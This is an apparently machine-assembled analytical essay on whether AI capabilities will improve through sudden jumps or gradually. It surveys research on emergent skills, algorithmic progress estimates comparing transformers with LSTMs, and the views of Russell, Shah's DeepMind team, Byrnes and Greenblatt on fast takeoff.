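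Zhao and colleagues could not afford to train large language models hundreds of times, so they took two versions of Qwen2.5, randomised a small part of each, and retrained them 80 times on each mixture of news and MMLU questions. When a tenth of the text came from MMLU, the 0.5-billion-parameter models split into two groups, while the 1.5-billion-parameter models consistently scored at about the level of guessing or better. The lower group scored near zero because its models did not answer in the required format. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how models learn to take a multiple-choice test than about how they learn law or history.

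The study supports part of each side's case. The addition task had a minimum model size. Successful models appeared abruptly once the networks had three layers, or once each layer had two attention heads, the parts that select which earlier text to use. But this minimum was well below the size at which most models succeeded. A single large model may lack a skill by chance, and the next one may gain it without any new method.

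### Many small jumps in one smooth curve

Michaud and colleagues propose how sudden acquisitions could add up to a smooth average. They suppose that a model learns separate units, which they call quanta. A unit might be a fact or a rule for continuing a list of numbers, and the model either has it or lacks it. Models learn the most useful units first. A few units help with a great deal of text, while a vast number help with very little.

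More exactly, they assume that the share of text that needs the *k*th most common unit is proportional to k^−(α+1). With α at 0.083, text needs the thousandth unit about 147 times less often than the tenth. A model that has learned the first *n* units still does badly wherever the text needs a later one, and the shares for all the later units add up to roughly a multiple of n^−α. If each unit takes up the same number of parameters, a network ten times as large learns ten times as many units. Its loss then falls along the power-law curve toward a minimum that no model can beat, because text is never fully predictable.

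To check that this could happen, they gave small networks 500 kinds of puzzle, some much more common than others. In each, the network received a string of 100 zeros and ones and had to work out whether three particular positions contained an odd or even number of ones. For each kind of puzzle, the loss stayed level and then dropped. The drops came at different times, so the average loss declined smoothly.

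Real language models fit the theory less neatly. In the Pythia family, the loss on some words fell sharply at one model size, but on most words it fell gradually over several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the words that improved gradually depend on several units. This explanation makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any gradual improvement could be the sum of jumps too small to see. They admit that their riskiest assumption is probably that *everything* a model learns is discrete, and that some of the sharp drops might be noise. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training.

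How smoothly a model improves also seems to depend on its training data. Berman, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Quantum Models Scale Like LLMs?*, trained a transformer on measurements of interacting atoms. As the amount of data grew, the loss closely followed a power law near a critical point, where the atoms form patterns at many scales at once, but the fit was much worse away from that point. This is consistent with the idea that language models improve smoothly because text contains both very common and very rare things to learn.

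Newer studies have looked for the small jumps directly. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) studied a small model learning to add three-digit numbers. They grouped the examples by how the loss on each one changed during training, and the groups corresponded to the positions of the digits. When they also split the loss by the direction in which training was moving the weights, they found another group, for carrying a digit to the next column, that did not show up in the ordinary loss curves. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) similarly reports sudden changes early in training that standard loss curves do not show.

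The most detailed evidence comes from Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each. One task was to give the next item in a repeating sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned this, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

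In a single training run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between two consecutive saved versions of the model. Developers had saved a version at least every 1,000 steps of the 143,000-step run, so the jump took less than 1 per cent of the training. Several attention heads changed what they selected at the same time. One began to select the previous token, and another began to copy what had followed an earlier occurrence of the same item. The model needed both to produce the right answer.

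Baherwani and colleagues then made 16 heads in the version from just before the leap select the same text as they did just after it. This restored most of the missing performance. Nearly everything else the task required was already in place, so this is a small example of Bostrom's last missing piece, and it resembles the hypothetical machine whose parts multiply. But training supplied that piece without a new idea from a researcher, and the result was one modest skill in a model hundreds of times smaller than GPT-3.

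### From one skill to general ability

Sudden gains in single skills are well documented, both from smaller to larger models and during the training of one model. Neither book predicted that ordinary training would produce them. Bostrom's closest example is a machine whose general reasoning system improves unnoticed, much as GPT-3's accuracy per token did.

A whole pretraining run is also fast, taking about as long as Bostrom's hypothetical machine takes to learn from reading the Library of Congress. But his machine surpasses human level, while a new language model has usually been only somewhat better than its predecessor.

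Some gains between generations were very large, such as GPT-4's on the bar exam. ChatGPT shocked even people in the field. *Emergence* (2025) reports that it seemed to have abilities that some had thought were a decade away or impossible. But their surprise shows only that they had not expected it. Tests of language models are too recent to have long trends, so it is hard to say whether any generation was ten years ahead of trend, as AI Impacts' definition of a discontinuity requires. The record of agents' time horizons is somewhat longer, and the main change in it has been faster doubling, with no single enormous step.

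Nobody has observed a jump in *general* ability like Bostrom's leapfrog, which Russell also thought possible if only one idea were missing. By late 2026, the same generation of models could prove famous theorems but still failed at most freelance projects, because different skills had reached human level at different times.

Sudden skills add up to gradual general ability only if they arrive separately. Suppose general ability consists of 1,000 skills, each of which appears overnight, and machines gain ten a month. General ability rises by one percentage point a month. If 400 of the skills all depend on the same missing part, it rises by 40 points on the day somebody supplies that part. The record so far shows that the skills machines have already gained did not all depend on one thing. It is much weaker evidence about the skills they still lack, several of which may require machines to retain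 what they learn from experience.

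## Whether the gains came from scale or from new ideas

Developers got many of these sudden skills by making models larger, which seems to count against Russell's view that more data and computing power would not be enough. But the methods they scaled up were fairly new. Spending the same money on the networks of 2014 would have produced much less capable models, and researchers have tried to measure the difference.

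### Five candidate breakthroughs

Five ideas since 2014 are the main candidates for a conceptual breakthrough, which by definition no feasible increase in resources could have replaced.

One is the transformer. In 2014 the best networks for text were recurrent, which means they read one word at a time and update a running summary after each. The most successful kind was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which learns what to keep in the summary. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, a recurrent network must calculate its summary after the second word before it can calculate its summary after the third, so extra chips do little to speed up training on a long text.

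Attention lets a network use earlier words directly. For each word, it scores how relevant the other words are and takes a weighted average of the information about them. Researchers had already added attention to recurrent networks. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues dropped the recurrent network's running summary and relied on attention alone. The resulting transformer can process every word of a training text at once, and it set a record in translation after twelve hours of training on eight chips. However, doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the computation attention needs, because it compares every pair of words.

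The transformer comes close to meeting the definition, because it let developers use far more chips at once. Other ideas may have been able to do the same. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a redesigned recurrent network reaches a lower loss than a transformer with the same computing power. The redesign also took new ideas, so this result does not show that making the original LSTMs larger would have been enough.

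Of the five, pretraining on raw text has the strongest claim to being a new idea. It let a network learn from pages that nobody had labelled, and nobody could have afforded to have billions of pages labelled by hand. It also solved a problem that had troubled Russell, that a machine needs knowledge to read and needs to read to gain knowledge. Language models existed well before 2014, but the idea that predicting text could teach a machine almost everything else was new.

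Compute-optimal training does not qualify as a conceptual breakthrough. After OpenAI published its scaling laws in 2020, developers spent most of their growing budgets on larger models and little on more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as the earlier Gopher, and was trained on four times as much text. It did better on a wide range of tests with the same computing power. The correction was valuable, but developers could have made up for the mistake with a larger budget.

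Training on human feedback made models much more useful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. People preferred a feedback-trained model of GPT-3's own size 85 per cent of the time, but this fell to 71 per cent when GPT-3 was given a few examples in its prompt, so GPT-3 evidently had some of the ability already. Feedback may have been a breakthrough in getting models to do what people ask, but probably not in expanding what they could do.

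The remaining candidate is reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, which produced the reasoning models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls it probably the greatest single leap in AI performance of the last few years. Reinforcement learning was an old idea, and in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that it began to work on language models partly because pretraining had made them good enough to succeed sometimes, and so earn a reward. One estimate is that reasoning improved models as much as ten times more pretraining would, which is less than two years' growth in budgets. But nobody has shown that ten times more pretraining would let a model work through a long proof, so it is unclear whether this idea meets the definition.

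### Measuring ideas in computing power

Researchers usually measure a new method by the computing power it saves. A method that reaches the same loss as the old one with half the computing power has a compute-equivalent gain of 2. Algorithmic progress is the combined gain from all such improvements.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated this gain from the test results of 231 models. They began with a scaling law, then let each parameter and each piece of training text count for more every year:

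Loss = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and t is the time in years. The constants a and b describe how quickly methods got better at using parameters and training text. The researchers chose the values that best fitted the 231 results.

"Algorithmic progress in language models" estimated that the computing power needed to train a model to a given loss had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Between 2014 and 2023 this would amount to a gain in efficiency of about 22,000-fold, or 14 doublings. Developers' actual use of computing power grew about a millionfold, or 20 doublings. In a separate calculation, scale accounted for 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in performance. The transformer reduced the computing power needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to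 nearly two years of algorithmic progress.

These figures are rough. Ho and colleagues did not directly observe a gain near 22,000, and their method cannot separate better algorithms from better data. It also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods in any given year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho accepts that correcting this assumption could lower the estimated rate of progress by up to a factor of nine. He still thinks progress is fast, and guesses that methods and data together now improve efficiency about tenfold a year, with a likely range of twofold to fiftyfold.

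Better data may account for much of the gains. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, paired model designs from 2019 to 2025 with text collections from different years. In their small models, newer text gave a gain of 12 and newer designs a gain of 3.7. All the designs were transformers, so the experiment does not measure the gain from inventing the transformer.

### Where the gains came from

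Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the gains to particular ideas. In ablation experiments, they replaced parts of a small modern transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more computing power the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two.

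The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying their separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, gave a predicted 21.7-fold increase in efficiency, but a modern transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. Including published estimates for improvements not tested in the experiments raised the total to about 76-fold, but Ho and colleagues' figure was still about 290 times too large.

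Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, to see whether the gain changed with scale. They put the minimum possible loss at 1.9, and the loss above that minimum followed these curves:

LSTM: 39.7 × C^−0.067

Early transformer: 74.9 × C^−0.089

C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The transformer's loss falls faster as C grows, so its advantage increases with scale. Setting the two curves equal gives the computing power that an LSTM would need to match it:

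| Operations used to train the transformer | How many times as many an LSTM needs |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 14 |
| 10^18 | 62 |
| 10^20 | 280 |
| 10^22 | 1,300 |

The improvements made to transformers after 2017 did not behave like this, and gave about the same gain at every size tested.

For a typical notable model of 2023, trained with about 10^22 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. This is the product of gains of roughly 352-fold from moving to the transformer, 3.7-fold from compute-optimal training and 2.6-fold from everything else. Because the gains multiply, the researchers compare the sources on a logarithmic scale, in effect counting doublings. The transformer accounted for 8.5 of the 11.7 doublings, or 72 per cent, and compute-optimal training raised the combined share to 88 per cent.

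The extrapolation is the weak point, because the LSTM experiments stopped at about a hundred-thousandth of the computing power of the 2023 models. If the difference between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total gain could be anything from 485 to 35,860. The researchers also acknowledge that there might be better settings for large LSTMs, which few people have tried to scale. In their checks, the two largest ideas still accounted for most of the total. The finding that the transformer accounts for a large share is therefore more reliable than the exact figure of 3,360, but it covers only pretraining up to 2023.

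By these numbers, the transformer narrowly misses the strict definition. The computing power used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, so a factor of 1,300 is about five years of growth, and larger LSTMs could eventually have caught up with the transformers of 2023. In practice, catching up would have been harder than the number of operations suggests, because LSTM training is difficult to spread over many chips.

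### Why a decisive idea can arrive gradually

The transformer's benefit grew with the computing power used for training, so nobody could have had its full benefit in 2017, when nobody was training language models with 10^22 operations. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that as computing power grows, the efficiency of modern transformers relative to LSTMs rises by about 63 per cent a year, but their efficiency relative to a plain transformer does not rise. What looks like steady algorithmic progress could therefore come largely from using one old idea with more computing power.

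An idea whose benefits grow with scale may look unimpressive when first tested. Gundlach and colleagues consider methods that make small models worse and large ones better, which a researcher with a small budget would sensibly abandon. One real example is asking a model to write out its reasoning, which in 2022 helped only the largest models.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that adopting a new method takes time because developers have to make it work well on existing chips and fit it into their software and habits. The report concludes that if AI needs a major conceptual breakthrough, using that breakthrough at scale could take many years after the discovery. The transformer is a good example, since ChatGPT came out five years after it.

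Reinforcement learning on checkable answers took effect much faster than the transformer did. DeepSeek roughly matched OpenAI's o1 within about four months. In October 2025, a little over a year after o1, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* credited recent advances mainly to training models to reason and letting them work longer on each question, rather than to larger models. Reinforcement learning was probably faster because capable base models and large data centres already existed, whereas they still had to be built after the transformer was introduced.

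### Was Russell wrong?

On one reading, Russell was wrong because the gains came from bigger computers and more data. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides the best evidence for this. It compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and found that computing power explained 80 to 90 per cent of the best models' performance. The computing power behind the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold, while improvements shared across the industry were equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase.

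The timing is also evidence against Russell's view, because the transformer, pretraining on raw text and an early form of learning from human feedback all existed before his book came out. He expected his imagined team of experts to fail with the best ideas of the time, but GPT-4 was built largely on those ideas and did well on exams in many subjects.

But the study by Mertens and colleagues cannot show that ideas mattered little. By 2022 all the leading developers used transformers and pretraining, and ideas they all shared cannot explain differences in performance between their models. The study also ends just as reasoning models were spreading.

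On the opposite reading, Russell was right that the field needed new ideas. LSTMs would have needed far more computing power to do what transformers did, and the gains since 2024 have depended heavily on a new training method. Models also still lack a good way to keep learning from experience, and more pretraining has not given them one.

This defence is weak because researchers did not find the ideas Russell asked for, which were methods for forming concepts and discovering abstract actions. Language models learned to do much of both as a by-product of predicting text, through methods that mainly made it easier to use more data and chips. If any useful invention counts in his favour, almost nothing could have proved him wrong.

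A third possibility is that he and his critics drew the line between ideas and scale in the wrong place. The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted show why it is hard to divide the credit. This table gives the loss above the minimum, again relying on the extrapolation:

| Network | 10^16 operations | 10^22 operations |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 3.36 | 1.33 |
| Early transformer | 2.82 | 0.83 |

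The same two loss curves can be correctly described in a way that favours scale or in a way that favours new ideas. Going from the small LSTM to the large transformer lowers the loss by about 2.5. Scale alone lowers it by 2.0, so scale seems to deserve 80 per cent of the credit. But without the transformer, reaching a loss of 0.83 would take 1,300 times as much computing power, which makes the transformer seem indispensable.

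Ideas and scale also help each other. Patel and Han argue that newer model designs were valuable mainly because they made larger amounts of computing power usable, since big training runs otherwise break down or run out of memory. Scale can also make ideas easier to find. Forethought points out that in 2026 even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM, so researchers could hardly have kept overlooking the transformer. If so, such breakthroughs are more predictable than Russell thought, because researchers are more likely to find them as computing power grows.

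Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations behind two leading models and estimated that researchers could have developed half of them with no more computing power than it took to train GPT-2. For some tasks, computing power may also be unable to replace an idea. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes doing the same task with less computing power from being able to do a new task. He finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Similarly, a million copies of a weak model might never be able to do a task that one better model can do.

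The third reading fits pretraining best, because the transformer helped much more at large scale. Even on that reading, Russell's prediction about the imagined team was too pessimistic about language and inherited knowledge. His case is stronger for reasoning and learning from experience, where a larger version of the 2019 methods might well have fallen short.

### What evidence would settle it

The most direct test would be to train one model with the methods of 2019 and the computing power and amount of text available in 2026, and another with the methods of 2026 and the computing power and amount of text available in 2019. If the first model could read, reason and carry out long tasks nearly as well as current models, most of the gains came from scale. If it failed badly and the second did well, most came from new ideas. If both were weak, the gains required scale and new ideas together.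 Nobody seems to have run the full experiment, which would be very expensive.

The evidence is partial. Ho reports that gpt-oss-20b, a recent OpenAI model, did substantially better than GPT-3 on the MMLU exams with the same training computation. This favours new ideas, though better data could explain much of the difference. Forethought cites studies in which reinforcement learning on checkable answers stops helping small models much sooner than large ones, which suggests this idea needed scale.

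A cheaper test would be to train LSTMs with a thousand or ten thousand times the computing power that Gundlach and colleagues used. If the LSTMs fell behind transformers as predicted, the estimate of the transformer's value would be much more secure. If they caught up, the transformer would seem useful but not necessary. If they stopped improving altogether, no amount of computing power would let them match the transformer, which would then be a conceptual breakthrough in the strictest sense.

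## Whether a sudden jump is still expected

People who agree about where past progress came from still disagree about whether AI needs another new idea to reach the human level, and about whether its abilities would jump once somebody had that idea. All four combinations of answers have supporters.

### Who thinks an idea is missing

Russell still expects a sudden jump. In January 2026 he told the German business newspaper Handelsblatt (2026) that reasoning models were closer to human-level AI than plain language models, because they add a systematic search through possible steps of thought. He thought that even this was probably not enough, and that the field needed new ideas. He declined to tell the interviewer what they might be.

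He gave a technical reason on a podcast the following month. According to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), a summary of the episode, he complained that since 2012 the field had trained almost nothing but circuits, although programs can express far more. A circuit carries out a fixed number of steps, so to add two numbers it needs separate parts for every digit, and it fails once the numbers get too long. A short program can add numbers of any length by repeating one step for each digit. Russell also said that AI might need four or five billion examples to learn something a person learns from four or five.

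The complaint about circuits applies much more to a network that answers immediately than to a reasoning model. A reasoning model writes text, reads it back and continues, so it can repeat steps as a program does. An agent can also write a program and run it. The complaint about examples is stronger. A trained model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, but only after pretraining on more text than anybody could read, and it does not keep what it learns from those examples.

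Russell's expectations about timing have changed more than his diagnosis. In 2019 his timeline was about eighty years. He later told Handelsblatt that his gut feeling was a 25 per cent chance of the breakthroughs coming before the investment bubble bursts, meaning before investors lose patience with companies that cannot deliver what they promised. He set no date for that, but investors are unlikely to wait eighty years. If three independent ideas were missing, each would need about a 63 per cent chance of arriving in time to give a 25 per cent chance of getting all three. So either few ideas are missing, or they would tend to arrive together, or each is fairly likely to come soon. Any of these leaves much less time than the book did.

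Russell was too pessimistic about existing methods. In December 2025, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025) reported that he doubted chatbots would lead to human-level AI and suspected they had more or less reached a plateau. Over the next eleven months, the longest time horizons METR measured grew more than fivefold, partly on newer tasks, and a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Russell could still reply that neither result came from a machine that learns from a few examples.

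Many researchers shared his doubts about scaling. In a survey of 475 people, most of them academics, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce human-level AI. The figure is now old for such a fast-moving field, and it depends on what each person counted as a current approach. Reasoning models had then been public for only six months. The question covered only whether scaling would be enough, so the 76 per cent could include people who expected a sudden jump as well as people who expected forty years of small steps.

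*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) discusses another series of surveys, which covered the speed of change. Since 2016, most of the AI researchers who answered have seen at least about an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times as fast within five years of machines outperforming people at every task. The median estimate for explosive growth within two years was 20 per cent. These questions are about what happens *after* human-level AI, so a researcher can consistently doubt that scaling will produce it and still expect rapid change once it arrives.

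Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, thinks the field has entered a new age of research after an age of scaling that lasted from 2020 to 2025. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he predicts scaling up models another hundredfold would make a difference but not transform what they can do. But Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the news site Axios in 2026 that scaling existing techniques might be enough to let AI keep learning after training, or that it might take one or two breakthroughs.

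Yann LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025 to build AI that learns how the physical world behaves, thinks language models cannot reach the human level. But in a 2024 podcast interview with Lex Fridman, he expected gradual progress and dismissed the idea that somebody would discover the secret of human-level AI and switch it on.

François Chollet, co-founder of a prize for programs that solve unfamiliar puzzles, has blamed enthusiasm for language models for holding back other ideas. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeats his remark that OpenAI "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". He said this in 2024, before reasoning models, so it is weak evidence of what he thinks now. But if he was right, the delay could make a later jump larger, because developers who discover an idea ten years late will have far more computing power to apply to it.

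Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, rejects the whole debate. In an interview with Cerf (*Michael I. Jordan on AI*, 2026), he called superintelligence "a science-fiction term". Bengio and colleagues take the possibility seriously. In their *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they write that by 2030 progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or speed up dramatically.

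### Google DeepMind's case for continuity

In April 2025, Rohin Shah and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argued in detail against a sudden jump. Shah had already doubted, in his 2019 review of *Human Compatible*, that powerful AI needed the breakthroughs Russell described. He and his colleagues assume "approximate continuity", which means that general AI abilities improve fairly smoothly and predictably as computing power, data and research effort increase. Their safety plans depend on this assumption because they want to test their safeguards on each generation of models before the next one arrives, and those tests would help little if the next generation were suddenly far more capable.

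They can cope with sudden gains that are rare, affect only a few abilities at once, and don't take a model from completely unable to do a task to reliably able. Their assumption also sets no limit on how fast AI improves in calendar time. If research effort grew a hundredfold in a month, AI might improve enormously in that month without violating the assumption.

Shah and colleagues start from AI Impacts' finding that large jumps have historically been rare. They argue that this should hold in a field where thousands of people spend billions of dollars a year on the same goal, because the work divides into many smaller problems. If overall progress is the sum of the gains on these problems, a leap on one barely changes the total. With a hundred equal gains, for example, making one of them ten times as large raises the total by only 9 per cent. If a system needs every problem solved, solving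 one is not enough to make it work. Researchers also tend to make the easiest improvements first.

This reasoning fails in the case Bostrom described, because when only one obstacle is left, no other problem can hold the system back. Shah and colleagues allow for a different exception, in which a large enough change of method creates a new set of problems and a different rate of progress. They would then have to rethink their whole approach. They think this is unlikely because existing methods have most of the money and trained people, and because they know of no alternative that comes close to competing. But they admit that the rising cost of training gives investors a reason to look for cheaper methods.

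Their evidence from AI itself comes from tests that cover many abilities. One study they cite predicted scores on broad collections of tests for models with ten times as much computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Another predicted the average error on 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of the model's computing power. The first study's margin is wide enough that a model forecast to score 50 per cent could score 30 or 70, and a company might sell a model that scored 70 but abandon one that scored 30.

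On single tasks, the researchers found only a few cases in which a larger model went from guessing to more than 90 per cent, including GPT-3 on arithmetic word problems and GPT-4 on a test of whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Both gains followed a roughly tenfold or greater increase in training computation, which is rare from one leading model to the next. The researchers accept that finer scoring often makes such jumps disappear, but they warn against relying on this, because people may think of the right finer score only after seeing the jump.

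They also point out that a cheap new way of prompting or equipping a finished model could make it much more capable. If somebody outside the company discovered it, users everywhere would suddenly have access to abilities that nobody had tested for safety. Forecasts based on computing power would miss such a discovery because it would need no new training run.

Lastly, they consider specific reasons to expect a jump. The one they find most convincing is a threshold effect, in which reasoning becomes coherent enough to unlock many abilities at once. They respond with the example of asking a model to write out its reasoning, which gives better results than asking for an immediate answer only in large models. The average results of written reasoning improve smoothly with scale, and at that size they overtake the results of immediate answers. They add that other technologies also have thresholds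 but rarely improve in sudden jumps.

The example is a good answer to anyone who expects a jump from larger versions of existing models, but not to someone who expects one from a new method, because nobody can plot the results of a method that does not exist yet. The remark about other technologies only repeats the historical argument.

Progress since April 2025 has mostly fitted Shah and colleagues' assumption. Time horizons have grown faster than before, but without one enormous step. However, 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a jump in capabilities that then flattened out among the year's main pieces of evidence. Shah and colleagues allow for an occasional surprise like this, as long as it isn't too large or too general.

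### Byrnes's brain in a box

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025), an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, argues for a sudden jump that most of his colleagues no longer expect. He estimates that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. In 2025 Bostrom was still raising the possibility of a single key insight, and the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book of that year, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, allows for a dozen possible missing pieces. Byrnes's scenario is much more specific than either of these.

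He starts from the belief that language models will never become superintelligent, however much developers add to them, and he does not defend it in the essay. By his demanding standard, a human-level AI should be able to write a business plan, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars in annual revenue, with no human help at any point.

Byrnes's second premise is that a different and fairly simple learning algorithm could do all this. His evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which has about 100 million repeating units. He regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The instructions for building the whole brain fit into a small genome, and evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this one design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which their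 ancestors needed on the savannah. Nobody knows how the cortex works, although researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to find out.

Byrnes guesses that the algorithm would need very little computing power. He thinks a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch and run it at human speed. That would be less than a thousandth of the computing power developers used to train language models in 2022. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups could build one.

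In his fourth premise, he estimates that once the new method starts to look impressive, reaching superintelligence will take between zero and 30 more person-years of work. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario for the near future, puts the same work at millions of person-years.

Byrnes attributes the difference to how the two kinds of system learn. Language models became useful early because they imitate what people write, but this also makes it hard for them to go beyond human knowledge. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did. Most of the difficulty would therefore come before the system impressed anyone, and a system that could reach human level could keep improving. Its developers could also give it more artificial neurons, run it faster and make copies of it.

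Byrnes concludes from these premises that people would have at most two years' warning. In the fastest case, a single training run might take the method from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent within a week. The system would not have to improve itself. In terms of Bostrom's fraction, *AI 2027* predicts rapid change because effort grows even faster than difficulty, while Byrnes expects the difficulty to collapse. He guesses that this is probably five to 25 years away.

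The brain is good evidence for the second premise, because it learns far more than a language model can from far less data. It is weaker evidence for the other premises. A small genome limits how long the instructions can be, but short instructions can still be very hard to find, and a crude version of them may work badly for years.

The scenario also requires all four premises to be true. Someone who gives each a 60 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the scenario about a 13 per cent chance. A less extreme jump requires fewer premises. For example, if the new method needed a large data centre instead of a graphics card, AI could still leap past the human level, but only at the few companies that own one.

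### Would somebody have found it already?

Christiano's followers would say that if such a profitable method existed, somebody would have found it. Byrnes admits that discoveries of this kind are rare. He mentions wheels on suitcases, which people could have added long before they did, and the Riemann hypothesis, which remains unproved despite a million-dollar prize. He suggests that its proof might be elegant but hard to find.

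The Riemann hypothesis is now a less helpful example for Byrnes. Somebody may still find a short proof, but the first one has 17 million lines. It also came from months of work with a language model, and he expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, like code editors.

A different result supports him better. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes how OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a computer-checked proof. According to the hypothesis, the time needed to solve a famous logic problem must grow exponentially with the problem's size. Many able people had studied the problem for decades without finding the faster method that the refutation shows to exist, so their failure was poor evidence that there was none. But an algorithm can be faster in theory without being useful in practice, and a learning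 method has to be useful in practice to make AI more capable.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes a stronger objection in a comment on *Foom and Doom 1*. He expects a weaker version of the new method to come first. Developers would combine it with language models and run it on enormous clusters of chips, so its benefits would partly blend into the existing trend. He thinks a company would have been automating large parts of AI research on a much bigger cluster for more than a year before anybody could train a superintelligence on one graphics card. He expects the transition to take six months to a few years, with some chance of about a decade.

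Greenblatt also argues that the example of AlphaZero counts against Byrnes's view. He estimates that going from the level of a skilled human player to far above the best human takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power. Go and chess programs took many years to progress through the range of human skill, and programs that relied on human games and rules of thumb became quite strong before AlphaZero's methods appeared. If language models are like those earlier programs, they will automate a good deal of human work before the new method arrives.

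Another commenter observes that evolution works through small changes that are each useful, so the brain's algorithm probably doesn't need every part in place to work. Someone else replies by comparing it to a steam engine. Engineers developed the modern engine through a series of cruder ones that worked, but a person who copies it piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. This is a good reply because AI researchers could discover the brain's methods in a very different order from evolution.

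Byrnes replies to Greenblatt that weaker versions would exist, but hardly anyone would notice them because they would only do things that language models could already do. He also doubts that developers could improve a brain-like system by making it imitate people.

They disagree largely about how quickly the first version would improve. Suppose it needs a thousand times as much computing power as the final one. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, conservatively assume that better algorithms make AI about three times as efficient each year. At that rate the gap would take a little over six years to close, and at ten times a year it would take three. In an addition from July 2026, Byrnes argues that the long series of efficiency gains in language models comes largely from their dependence on data and computing power, and that a brain-like system would not need it.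 He also expects developers to fill any gaps quickly from the 100,000 or so papers neuroscientists have already written.

Greenblatt's slower path is more plausible, since new methods usually start out clumsy and large companies would be looking for early uses of this one. But existing data centres weaken his case a little, as he partly accepts. They could immediately run a method that uses a thousand times as much computing power as necessary. This hardware overhang could make the early stages go quickly, even if the later ones did not.

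### When AI looks for the ideas

The time Russell thought people would have depended on how fast they have ideas, and AI may soon be looking for ideas too. Genewein and colleagues, mainly at Google DeepMind, describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: scaling up existing methods, finding a new paradigm, combining huge numbers of AI agents, and using AI to improve AI. These could all happen at once. They suggest that people should perhaps prepare for a series of transformative changes instead of a single jump.

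They slightly overstate how secure the steady supply of improvements is. They attribute past efficiency gains largely to many small changes rather than to a few breakthroughs such as the transformer. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggested the opposite for pretraining, with the transformer supplying most of the gain. If a few large ideas produced most of the past gains, the next large one could also break the trend.

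In the earlier example of four missing ideas, each idea had a one-in-five chance of being found within five years, so the chance of finding all four in that time was one in 625. If AI made every search ten times as fast, the chance for each idea would rise to 89 per cent, and the chance for all four to 63 per cent. The need for several ideas would then no longer delay human-level AI by much.

It would still make progress somewhat more gradual. In this example, the first idea would arrive after about seven months on average, the second nine months later and the third after another thirteen. The last would take more than two further years on average, because only one search would be left. If the first three ideas were useful on their own, the world would see several large improvements in less than five years. If they were useless without the fourth, there would be very little progress and then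 one jump, as Bostrom feared. Faster research would bring the ideas sooner, but it would not change whether they are useful separately.

Improvements in AI could also speed up the search for further improvements. Shah and colleagues use an economic model of this feedback, which assumes that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers:

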